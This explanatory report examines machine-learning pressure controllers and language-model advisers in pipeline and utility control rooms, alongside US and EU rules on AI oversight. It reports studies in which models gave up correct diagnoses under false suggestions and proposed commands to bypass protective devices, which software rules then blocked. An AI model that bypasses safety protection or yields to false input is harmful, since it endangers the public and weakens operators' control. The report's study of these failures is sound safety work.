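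On the dead main, the program still has a correct reading from the far gauge but cannot use it to stop the accident, because the regulator senses almost zero pressure, which is below every setpoint the program may choose. If the regulator moves as fast as the one in the first dead-pipe example, lowering the setpoint from 14 to 9 delays its full opening by only about three seconds.

The utility could give the program a separate valve that it may close but not reopen. The program could then stop the overpressure, but a false high reading could make it cut off customers unnecessarily. Requiring two gauges in different places to show high pressure before the program closes the valve would reduce that risk.

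### Other limits on authority

Rate limits give people time to notice a mistake. In the example, staff have an hour before the setpoint reaches 14. But if a reading stays wrong, small changes add up, so the setpoint needs a fixed maximum too. Rate limits also delay correct responses, so a program that predicts a cold evening has to start raising the pressure early.

Filters check each action before the equipment carries it out. Bedei and colleagues used one on their engine, where a single bad command could cause serious damage. It compares the proposed action and the engine's current condition with the most similar earlier cases, and the engine receives only actions that pass. Because the filter uses the same sensors as the controller, a false reading can make it compare the action with the wrong cases. In a gas system, a filter that forbids opening the valve when the pressure is above 13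 inches would likewise allow it to open fully if the sensor wrongly read zero.

Luo and colleagues' program had 59 limits on its own actions and 24 on later readings, such as temperatures. The software could guarantee that its actions stayed within their limits, but could only predict whether the readings would. A limit on an action holds whatever the sensors read, provided that the limit itself does not depend on a reading.

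A gas utility could, for instance, prevent the program from opening a valve more than 40 percent. If the valve gives 12 inches at 30 percent open and each further percentage point adds 0.2 inches, the pressure cannot exceed 14 inches, even if the sensor fails. On a colder evening, the network might need the valve 50 percent open to maintain 12 inches, but the limit would leave only 10 inches at the station. The utility could relax the limit in cold weather, but the limit would then depend on a thermometer reading.

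Gamble and Gao describe another safeguard, which returns control to conventional rules if the learned program breaks a limit. This helps if the program has made a bad decision from good readings. If the sensor is at fault, a simple regulator connected to the same sensor may be worse, as the El Paso accident showed. A false reading within the normal range may not trigger the switch at all. A fallback for bad readings has to use another sensor or briefly hold the valve still.

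Restricting the program to advice can work if the person receiving it has other evidence, such as a second gauge or a call from a technician. If the person and the program have only the same false reading, the person has little reason to disagree. Google's experience also suggests that this restriction may not last, since its staff found the recommendations laborious to carry out and asked for automatic control.

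Independent protection, such as a shutoff valve with its own sensor on the station's outlet, works even if all of these limits fail. A utility can install it without understanding how the learned program makes decisions. But it acts only when the pressure is already dangerous, and it may cut off customers, so the other limits are still worthwhile.

### Many readings instead of one

The best argument for learned control is that a fixed regulator relies on a single reading and cannot check it. A learned controller can combine pressures from several places with flow, weather and its own past actions. In principle, it could detect a dead main within minutes and use another gauge to keep the network running.

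Whether it would do so depends on how training distributes its trust. Suppose a controller estimates the network's pressure from a station gauge *y*₁ and a distant gauge *y*₂, after correcting for friction:

*estimate* = *wy*₁ + (1 − *w*)*y*₂

If both gauges always agree in training, any value of *w*, the weight on the station gauge, gives equally good results. If their errors are random and independent, the most accurate combination gives more weight to the more precise gauge. With typical errors of 0.1 inches at the station and 0.3 inches at the distant gauge, the best *w* is 0.9.

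Now the station gauge ends up on a dead main and falls to zero. The controller keeps its estimate at 12 inches, so the real pressure rises to 12/(1 − *w*):

| Weight on the station gauge | Real pressure in the network |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 inches (0.5 psi) |
| 0.5 | 24 inches (0.9 psi) |
| 0.9 | 120 inches (4.3 psi) |

The weight that works best in ordinary service produces ten times the intended pressure. This could cause house fires, though it may still be less dangerous than a regulator that relies on the station gauge alone and opens fully. A neural network could learn to ignore a gauge that disagrees strongly with the others, but only if its training included such disagreements.

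Extra readings also create more ways to fail. An engineer can work out on paper what a spring-operated regulator does when its sensing line breaks. Luo and colleagues' program used 50 readings, so there are 1,225 pairs that could fail together. If each sensor can fail in four ways, there are 19,600 possible two-sensor failures, and the program's response to one may reveal little about its response to another.

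One workstation could test the software on all 19,600 combinations in just over five days, since simulating five minutes takes about 23 seconds at the speed of Torraca Neto and colleagues' simulator. Engineers can also examine the controller directly. Montana and colleagues approximated theirs with a simpler model that people could understand. Luo and colleagues changed one setting at a time, and a tester could adapt this method to readings by lowering one pressure reading while keeping the others high, then checking whether the controller opens the valve.

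Such tests cover only the version of the controller that was tested. Luo and colleagues retrained their program every day, and Guo and colleagues designed theirs to keep learning during operation, with training cycles of less than ten seconds. A utility could instead keep the controller unchanged until a new version has passed the same tests. The controller would then adapt more slowly to changes in the network, but retraining on a false reading could not change it before the tests were repeated.

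## AI advisers in utility control rooms, 2023 to 2026

An AI adviser recommends actions to a person but does not operate equipment. Most recent advisers use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Utilities have mainly started by using them for modest tasks, such as finding the right procedure.

California ISO, which runs most of the state's power grid, was testing a system called Genie in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Staff who review requests to take equipment out of service may have to search hundreds of documents. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how Genie, which makes no predictions, directs them to the few documents and paragraphs most relevant to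 each request.

Equipment makers sell advisers that also read live data. Emerson's *Ovation Virtual Advisor Brings Trusted Industrial AI to Power and Water Operations* describes one that runs inside the control systems of power and water plants and helps with troubleshooting. It shows the evidence for its answers and does not intervene in control, according to Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control*. Honeywell launched an assistant in March 2026 after pilots with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies. It forecasts trouble from past and current plant data. *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (Payne, 2026) reports the company's figure of five to ten minutes' warning on average, which does not show how many of the predicted incidents never happened.

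Other projects are at an earlier stage. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, a US national laboratory's program that combines a language model with simulations of the grid. One intended use is handling a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour, too many for anyone to read properly. DISTRIBUTECH's *How Generative AI Can Enhance Utility Network Operations Centers* (2026) reports that Southern California Edison is developing a tool that answers questions about faults in its telecommunications equipment. King's *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that New York utilities use AI for inspections, outage modeling and customer service.

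None of these accounts describes an adviser that interprets pipeline leak alarms. The evidence on how well such advice works comes from simulated chemical plants and power grids, and from industrial machines.

### From readings to a diagnosis

A language model has no direct connection to a pipe, so other software has to select some readings, turn them into text and add them to the question. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a simple example from a laboratory rig for reactor research. When a person asks whether it is safe to increase power, the software adds the rig's current readings to the question before the model answers.

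*Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025) found that language models diagnosed faults better from summary statistics than from raw sensor data. But a summary can hide a sudden change. At Marshall, the pressure was 486 psi just before the rupture and near zero afterwards. If it had been steady until then, its average over the 24 hours before the first restart would have been about 280 psi, which looks normal. A summary that began at the restart would have left out the drop, as the night shift leads did when they checked the records.

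Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, describe a more complete adviser for a simulated plant that makes acetone. It works in four steps:

1. A statistical monitor checks 42 values every half minute, including what the plant's controllers are doing. It reports a fault after three abnormal samples in a row.
2. The language model receives the most abnormal values, active alarms, recent trends, the state of the pumps and a catalogue of possible faults.
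3. It returns a ranked list of faults, with evidence for and against each one and checks that a person could make to tell them apart.
4. The software looks up related equipment and procedures, and the model proposes up to three commands from a fixed menu.

The catalogue keeps the model from inventing faults, but it also prevents the model from identifying any fault that isn't listed. The model could have identified the fault in the Merrimack Valley only if the catalogue had already included "sensing line on an abandoned main".

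An AI adviser also has only the information entered into it. Its data would not have shown that a crew in Lawrence had just cut a bypass, or that ships' anchors had dragged the San Pedro Bay pipeline out of place. At Marshall, residents reported a smell to a 911 center that had no link to Enbridge. A model can raise the question of whether anyone is working on the line, but only if its designers or users prompt it to consider that possibility.

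A gas company may therefore benefit more from using AI to search documents before work begins than to interpret alarms afterwards. NiSource warned in a 2015 notice that a closed valve could cut a regulator off from the pressure it was supposed to sense. A tool like Genie might have shown that warning to the engineer planning the South Union Street project. But some records of the sensing lines were in books that technicians carried in their vehicles, and software cannot search those until somebody scans them.

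### Accuracy on simulated faults

Vyas and Mercangöz tested fault diagnosis on 20 scenarios, half of them with more than one fault. GPT-5 nano, a small language model from 2025, ranked a true fault first in 15 scenarios. The larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18, and a simple rule-based program did so in 14. All three ranked a true fault in their top three every time.

One of the faults was a reactor pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar too low. A controller that holds this reading at 3.0 bar pushes the real pressure towards 4.2 bar. At 4.0 bar, a separate protective system cuts the heating and opens a vent. The simulation gives this system correct readings, so the sensor fault does not affect it.

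In a separate test, the monitor detected the sensor fault within a minute because the reading no longer matched the others. Identifying the cause was harder, and some of the first choices were wrong because they confused a low-reading sensor and a partly blocked vent, which have similar early symptoms.

The larger test in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) comes closer to the situation at Marshall, because the language model had to decide whether to accept another program's diagnosis. Kim used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, classified 150 runs as normal or as one of five faults, first from the readings alone and then with the answer of a specialist program that Kim had trained on other runs.

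The specialist was right and a model's own first answer was wrong in 295 cases, while the reverse was true in 99.

| What the models received | Correct diagnoses | Correct specialist answers they failed to use | Correct answers of their own they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings only | 64.7% | – | – |
| Readings and the specialist's answer | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with an instruction not to defer automatically to either source | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
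| The same instruction, with the model's own first answer | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

The specialist alone scored 83.3 percent, so on average the plant would have been better off without the language model. Always choosing the right source when the two disagreed would have given 92.8 percent. The models missed most of that gain because they failed to use the specialist's answer in nearly half of the cases where it was right and they were wrong. The analyst at Marshall made the same kind of mistake when he set aside a correct leak alarm.

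In the last row, showing a model its earlier diagnosis made it much less likely to accept a correction. This matters for how utilities set up these systems, because a chat that runs through a whole shift automatically includes the model's earlier answers in the text it receives. A utility could avoid the problem by asking for a fresh diagnosis after each new alarm, giving the model all the earlier readings but not its earlier conclusion.

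The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. Claude Opus 5.5 never gave up a correct answer, but it also never accepted a correction from the specialist. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 percent of the corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Neither tendency is safe in every setting, and a utility that replaces one model with another could go from an adviser that rejects valid corrections to one that accepts wrong ones, even if it changes nothing else. Letting four of the models reason for longer made their unaided answers about five percentage points more accurate but had no clear effect on how well they used the specialist.

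Kim chose a specialist program because it made enough mistakes to study, so the gap of six percentage points may not apply to other programs. The gap is also statistically uncertain, with a range from less than one point to 12. Neither study measures false alarms over a normal year. Five-sixths of Kim's runs and all 20 of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios contained a fault, while a pipeline may run for decades without a rupture.

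### When somebody suggests the wrong cause

Kim also tested false advice on data from a real machine that etches semiconductors. The advice led the models to change six of their 23 correct diagnoses. When they answered the same questions again without the advice, they changed none of the 23.

A control room operator may include a false suggestion when questioning an AI adviser. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) tested models with user statements that conflicted with sensor data. The sensors were right in every test, but their numerical readings hardly influenced the models' answers. The problem was specific to numerical data, so a general distrust of sensors was apparently not the cause.

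Tired people tend to ask leading questions. "We have column separation at Marshall again, how long will it take to fill?" assumes a diagnosis, and a number of minutes would sound like a helpful answer while leaving that diagnosis unchecked. Software could reduce this risk by diagnosing the readings before the model receives the question, and by describing them in words as well as numbers, such as "far below the pressure expected after ten minutes of pumping". The utility would still have to test whether this works with its own model.

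Grid researchers often use other software to check what a language model proposes. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) uses a model to propose lists of actions that conventional grid software can check before anyone carries them out. GridDebugAgent, a program in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), tests its repairs in a simulated network and looks for remaining faults. Such checks catch many bad actions, but a wrong action can pass if the simulation still includes a main that the crew has isolated.

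### What happens if people follow the advice

In the rest of their study, Vyas and Mercangöz sent the language model's recommendations straight to the simulated plant, so the results indicate what would happen if staff followed all of its advice. Without any intervention, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

Some versions checked each recommendation first. One used the same language model to review it, and another simulated the next 30 minutes. A third applied rules from *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging proposed actions separately from the diagnosis behind them. The rules require, among other things, evidence from a trusted record, permission for the action and the correct procedure.

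| Check before acting | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano deciding repeatedly | Shutdowns, GPT-5 nano deciding only on new events | Shutdowns, Llama 3.2 3B deciding only on new events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| Second opinion from the same model | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Even unchecked advice was better than doing nothing. Much of the benefit came from simple steps, such as starting a spare pump when the main one failed. But in one scenario, where a tank was leaking, the unchecked program made things worse by lowering the tank's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the program had done nothing.

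The second opinion did little good. Both opinions came from the same model, so they were likely to share the same errors, as the two analysts at Marshall did. The simulation worked from an exact copy of the plant, which no utility has. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two shutdowns could be chance. They also paused the plant while the program worked, which took several minutes for some decisions.

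A person who reviews the advice could catch some of these mistakes. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment suited to testing this, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. One group had alarms and procedures on the screen. Another group also had a box that showed the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and suggested what to do. Participants who agreed with the suggestion had to acknowledge it and then follow it.

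Comparing two such groups shows whether advice helps on average. To learn whether people would have questioned the diagnosis at Marshall, researchers would also have to include convincing but wrong suggestions. Participants in an earlier study, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, followed bad advice almost as often as good. If an adviser is right three times in four and people respond as those participants did, 23 percent of the advice they follow will be wrong, compared with 25 percent without any human review.

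### The analyst at Marshall and the AI adviser

The night analyst gave the crew a single plausible explanation, column separation. A language model can do the same, and more fluently than a person under pressure. GPT-5 nano's first choice was wrong in a quarter of the acetone plant's scenarios, and an adviser that displayed only that choice would not have shown the correct one, which was lower on its list.

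He also told the crew "false alarm" without saying which pressures he had considered, and they assumed that he had checked all of them. An AI adviser that displays "probable sensor fault, 92 percent" can lead operators to make the same assumption. The percentage makes the diagnosis look more exact but doesn't show whether the software received the reading that matters.

His role grew in small steps, from judging whether the software worked to proposing a restart. Vendors make it easy to expand an AI adviser's role in a similar way. OATI's *AI Genie* offers agents ranging from a "Workflow Agent" through an "Advisor Agent" to an "Autonomy Agent". Somebody has to approve buying the next agent, but staff can also expand the role without buying anything, by asking a document-search tool whether they should restart the line. Misra and colleagues' framework sets in advance whether a program may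 advise, propose actions for approval or act within limits. The program cannot raise its own level by claiming that the situation requires it.

The people in charge deferred to the analyst because he seemed to know more than they did. His 20 years in control rooms made him hard to contradict. OATI advertises Genie as trained on more than 30 years of energy knowledge, and a supervisor who doesn't understand how Genie works could be similarly reluctant to contradict it.

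An AI adviser has several advantages over the analyst. The analyst thought checking pressures was the control-room operator's job, while one program can receive the pressures, leak alarms and volumes together. It could have calculated within seconds that about 700 cubic meters of oil were missing, and searched the records back to the previous evening. It also doesn't get tired at 4 a.m. or worry about contradicting a colleague.

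A utility can also test an AI adviser on hundreds of past events before using it and repeat the tests after every update, which nobody could have done with the analyst. The night at Marshall is the obvious test case, but the utility should change the names, distances and pressures. The NTSB's report is public and may be in a language model's training data, so an unaltered replay may only show that the model can repeat the report's findings.

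Other differences favor the analyst. He recognized that the pressure readings from Niles came from behind closed valves, and corrected them by hand. An AI adviser could do this only if someone had recorded the valve positions and given it the record. The analyst's mistakes also affected only one company, whereas many utilities using the same model may all misread the same unusual pattern.

Investigators could interview the analyst and read the transcripts of his telephone calls. Reconstructing an AI system's decision depends on what the utility saves. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) says most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which information an AI system had used or why it acted as it did. To learn from a mistake, a utility has to store the exact readings and text the model received, its answer and the model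 version.

### Changing the form of the advice

An adviser could list several explanations, each with a reading that would distinguish it from the others. Vyas and Mercangöz's program already does this, and the true fault was always among the first three. In scenarios with several faults, however, the list counted as correct if it included just one of them. The study did not measure whether the list improved decisions.

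A check meant to tell two explanations apart also has to be safe. At Marshall, the crew could have distinguished column separation from a rupture by pumping long enough to refill the 632 cubic meters that had drained away, which would have taken about 25 minutes at the rate they were pumping. If the line was broken, that test would have spilled up to 165,000 gallons of oil. The crew could also have looked up the terrain, found the sudden pressure drop in the records or sent someone to walk along the line, and an AI adviser should list checks like these, which need no pumping, first.

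An AI adviser could also state which sensors its advice is based on. Emerson's adviser displays its supporting evidence, and the rules in the acetone plant rejected recommendations that cited readings missing from the trusted record. This check catches invented evidence, but it would have accepted the Niles readings, which were genuine and came from the wrong side of a valve. The advice should therefore include where each sensor is connected and when someone last confirmed that location.

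Kim's results suggest that better evidence can make false advice less likely to change a model's diagnosis. In a test on faulty bearings, all seven models received the vibration data in two versions, a general summary and a detailed version with added measurements and an explanation of which frequencies indicate which fault. Among the cases that a model diagnosed correctly from both versions, the share of diagnoses overturned by false advice was about 25 percentage points lower, on average, with the detailed version. Grouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem had no clear benefit, so it was probably the added physical information that helped. For a pipeline, such information might be the pressure expected at each station if the line were intact.

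A third remedy is to rule out the most dangerous cause first, even if it is unlikely. Suppose an adviser estimates a 90 percent chance of column separation, an 8 percent chance of a faulty sensor and a 2 percent chance of a rupture. At Marshall's costs, a 2 percent chance of the damage from the two restarts is an expected loss of about $12 million, some 60 times the cost of a day's shutdown. The adviser should therefore list the rupture first, although it is the least likely cause, and show what evidence would rule it out.

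None of these studies tested checking for a rupture first. Misra and colleagues' rules come closest because they require a recommendation to identify the relevant hazard, but identifying a hazard is easier than ruling it out. That check also takes time, and Enbridge's analysts received thousands of calls about alarms a year, so the first checks would have to be quick ones that software can make on its own. A person would walk the line only if those checks could not rule out a leak. Misra and colleagues also count "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor. This gives designers a way to reward a model for indicating uncertainty, which a test of diagnostic accuracy alone does not.

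### No power to silence an alarm

Vyas and Mercangöz's program can acknowledge an alarm, but doing so does not clear the condition that caused it. None of its commands can change a protective limit or bypass a protective device, and the software enforces this whatever the language model proposes. In a separate test with 20 deliberately improper proposals, the rules blocked 12, including four attempts to bypass protection.

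Instructing an AI adviser to "never disable an alarm" is a weaker safeguard than giving it no command that can disable one, because the instruction works only if the model follows it. A utility should therefore give the adviser a connection that can read data but cannot send commands, and keep passwords for other systems where the adviser cannot access them.

The analyst at Marshall did not switch off the leak alarm, but calling it false meant the crew did not have to call regional management. Even with no control over any equipment, an AI adviser could have the same effect if staff may copy its classification into the log. Staff should therefore still need a measurement to clear a leak alarm, such as matching volumes at both ends of the line, and the adviser's opinion should not count as one.

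## Official rules on what AI may decide and who may override it, 2025 and 2026

Utilities that do not let an AI adviser clear alarms do so largely by choice, because the most detailed official advice on AI in utilities is voluntary and the EU's binding requirements will not apply until December 2027.

### Guidance from nine agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and run physical equipment. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on December 3, 2025, with the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed first. The guidance creates no legal duties.

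The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these systems, because it may be unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. People remain responsible for physical safety. The agencies also advise companies to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before staff notice them.

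A gas regulator can open fully within seconds, too quickly for anyone to approve each movement of its valve. For AI that changes control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors, which can both keep up with the valve, or points at which a person has to step in.

The guidance also recommends being able to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds set in advance for when to switch. The agencies do not say that the fallback needs its own sensor, so the fallback could act on the same false reading as the AI.

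They do want staff to learn to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature, voltage and their own senses. In Lawrence in 2018, a technician found the faulty station partly by hearing gas rush through its regulators.

Another concern is model drift, the loss of accuracy when new data no longer resembles the training data. The agencies note that changing a production process can affect a model's performance, and replacing a gas main is such a change. They advise operators to keep updating models with new data and to validate them in simulation before use. Neither step helps if the new data comes from a drifting gauge or the simulation still includes the old main.

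Companies should test the AI first on equipment built for the purpose, then on realistic systems that serve no customers, before trying it in live operation. They should also know how many false alarms to expect for each true one. Enbridge's crew at Marshall had no such figure for column separation near the station.

Two other recommendations are that companies log the AI's inputs and outputs with their times, which would help investigators after a mistake, and that vendors tell customers if they find signs that a product can give improper advice. Before buying any AI, a company should also consider whether an established technology would meet the need. A shutoff valve, for example, is often enough to protect against high gas pressure.

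### What US agencies and grid bodies have done

PHMSA's control-room rules, sections 192.631 and 195.446 of the federal code, already apply to many pipeline control rooms, whatever software they use. A company must define the duties of its control-room operators and of anyone with authority to direct or supersede them. When it adds or moves field equipment, it must check the on-screen readings against that equipment. Each month it must review false alarms, alarms that staff have switched off, and manually entered values left in place longer than maintenance requires.

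An AI adviser that changes how staff handle alarms would affect several of these duties. The rules protect less well against misplaced sensors, because a display can match its gauge exactly even when the gauge is on an abandoned main.

In September 2026 New York's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their AI policies. According to Utility Dive (2026), the commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. Its definition of AI includes systems that only make recommendations as well as those that control operations. The commission listed "functional brittleness" and invented answers among the risks, and acknowledged that it did not know how widely utilities used AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) describes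 the reports as twice-yearly and the requirement as among the first of its kind in the country. As described, the order does not limit what AI systems may decide.

Grid organizations have written more about possible uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a way to give control-room staff recommendations and help them decide faster at critical moments. According to the American Public Power Association, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the power grid, has also examined AI in real-time operations in a white paper. The white paper is not binding, unlike the corporation's standards.

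WaterISAC, the water sector's security information center, passed the joint guidance to utilities a day after publication in a notice titled *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). The center's own comment was about attackers who target control systems. But a pressure gauge on the wrong pipe can cause an accident without an attack, and a company that leaves AI safety to its cybersecurity staff may miss that kind of error.

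### Safety components under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing and operating the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines are not on that list, so this category would not cover an AI adviser on a crude oil line like the one at Marshall.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, convenience or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in its commentary *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the test based on failure can cover systems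 that at first seem unrelated to safety.

A program that lowers gas pressure to reduce leakage would probably count as a safety component under the amended text. Its purpose is efficiency, but a wrong setpoint could put out pilot lights or send too much gas into homes.

The European Commission takes a narrower view of utilities in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, before the amendment became law. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that to count as high-risk under the draft, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The company using it must also be officially designated a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at a large gas company and unregulated by this part of the Act at a small one. The guidelines are not binding,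 and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, gave the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from the draft:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| Predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | Yes |
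| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
| Warning a grid control room of a likely outage | No |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |

The two examples about anomalies in grid data are hard to tell apart because both leave the decision to a person. A vendor could place nearly the same product in either category by describing its purpose differently.

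The amendment postponed the requirements for these systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, the requirements apply from August 2, 2028.

### What human oversight has to include

Article 14 of the Act, which the amendment left unchanged, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

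- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, especially when it gives information or recommendations;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

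Under Article 26, the company using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supervisor on call at Marshall had the authority but not the technical knowledge.

Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest item on the list, since training people about it only partly reduced the resulting errors in Skitka and colleagues' experiments. The stop button needs more thought in a gas network than in a factory, because holding a valve in place, closing it or returning control of it to an ordinary regulator can each be dangerous.

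### Separating control from protection

Process-safety engineers have long dealt with control failures by adding a second system. IEC 61511, an international standard for chemical plants, refineries and similar sites, requires companies either to keep the normal control system separate enough that its failure cannot compromise the safety functions, or to build the control system to the safety standard. The two systems may not share a sensor whose failure would both upset normal control and disable the protection against that upset, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

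This separation makes it easier to justify using a learned controller for normal operation, but not using AI inside the protective device. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 builds, advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the three highest of its four safety integrity levels.

International bodies have since begun to address AI more fully. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, describes the risks of using AI in safety functions and ways to reduce them, but sets no requirements. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add them. In December 2025, CISA and its partners said that international AI standards were still written mainly for office computing, and warned that AI might not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

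### A working controller on the wrong main

Suppose a gas company in the EU replaces the regulators at a station like the one at Winthrop Avenue with a machine-learning controller, and a crew then shuts off the main that its sensing line is connected to. The AI Act would probably class the controller as high-risk if the company is a critical entity. This would hold even though the controller was working as designed, because the definition depends on what would happen if it failed.

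Article 26 comes closest to addressing the cause of the accident. It requires a company that controls the input data to ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, which pressure readings from an abandoned main are not. However, it does not require anyone to record where each sensing line ends or to check those records before closing a valve. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies and mentions backups as one way to do this, but a company might consider two gauges on the same main sufficient.

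The joint guidance has a similar gap. The agencies advise using alternative sensors, which would work if the second gauge were on the live network, but they do not specify where it should be. IEC 61511 is stricter because it requires an assessment of whether control and protection could fail together. Even so, an engineer could count two sensing lines as independent because they are separate pipes, as designers did under the federal "single incident" rule.

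PHMSA's proposed overpressure rule, which would require records of sensing lines and a review of changes, is more relevant to this accident than any of the texts on AI. The crew's work made the reading invalid, and a review of that work could have prevented the accident whether the station used a spring-operated device or a neural network.

### An adviser that calls a true alarm false

Suppose a language model used to advise a control room classifies a real gas leak alarm as false, and the crew keeps the line running. The joint guidance would seem to forbid this use, since deciding whether a pipeline is leaking is a safety decision. But the company could reply that its control-room operator made the decision and the model's output was only advice.

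That reply fails if the adviser's label determines which procedure applies, as the analyst's did at Marshall, because the adviser is then making part of the decision.

Under the Commission's draft, many such advisory tools might not have to meet the EU's requirements at all. The draft places its example, an outage-warning system, outside the high-risk category partly because a false warning does not cause an outage. That is fair for false warnings, but a false reassurance can keep a ruptured pipeline running. The draft also treats the tool as one precaution among several, yet control-room staff at Marshall set aside their other precautions after accepting the analyst's diagnosis.

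If an adviser is outside the category, Article 14 does not apply to it, although the article's warning about over-reliance mentions recommendations. The July amendment gives a basis for including leak advisers in the category, because their failure could endanger people nearby. A company that uses one would be prudent to meet Article 14 without waiting for a court to decide.

In the United States, the monthly review of false alarms that PHMSA requires of pipeline operators could expose an AI adviser that often dismisses real alarms as false. The review would come too late for the first leak the adviser dismissed, and reviewers would miss the errors if they relied on the adviser's own labels.

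### An override without a second reading

None of these texts clearly guarantees that a person with the power to override the AI also has an independent reading to base the decision on. Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to detect abnormal behavior, which implies some evidence, but an interface that displays the AI's own inputs might satisfy this. The joint guidance is more useful here because it advises companies to train staff to use other sensors.

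A second reading can help a control-room operator judge when to override an adviser. Suppose the adviser classifies 100 alarms and gets five wrong. An operator who sees only the adviser's data and rejects one answer in ten at random would, on average, correct half an error and overturn nine or ten correct answers. An operator who follows a separate gauge that exposes nine in ten errors and wrongly contradicts one in 20 correct answers would correct four or five errors and overturn about five correct answers.

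An operator with a reading that does not depend on the AI's sensors still needs time and a means of acting, such as the remotely operated valves that the control room in Columbus lacked in 2018. A rule on overrides would be more useful if it required all three.

### Cost, delay and lost benefits

Companies' complaints about the AI Act influenced the July amendment. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also accepted that the old definition of a safety component could make too many systems high-risk. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, explains that the postponement should mean companies have standards and guidelines before they must comply.

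A reasonable argument for delay is that a company that builds a system before the standards exist may have to rebuild it. Lawmakers responded to safety concerns by saying the changes would not reduce protection. But in the meantime, utilities can install AI without meeting the high-risk requirements.

Because of the delay, a learned controller that a privately owned utility puts into service before December 2, 2027 will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption could last for decades, because gas equipment often stays in service that long and a company could argue that retraining a controller every night leaves its design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

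Strict limits can also reduce the benefits of AI. A utility that required a person to approve every setpoint would probably reduce gas leakage by less than SGN projected from automatic pressure control. ERCOT's case for faster decisions is strongest in an emergency, when waiting for approval could make matters worse. But CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, said that AI's promise "must be matched with vigilance" (Beard, 2025, *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*).

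For gas pressure, a shutoff valve with its own sensor would let a utility keep most of the savings without having a person approve each setpoint. AI tools that advise on leaks have no equally simple safeguard, because a small leak may never trigger an automatic shutdown.
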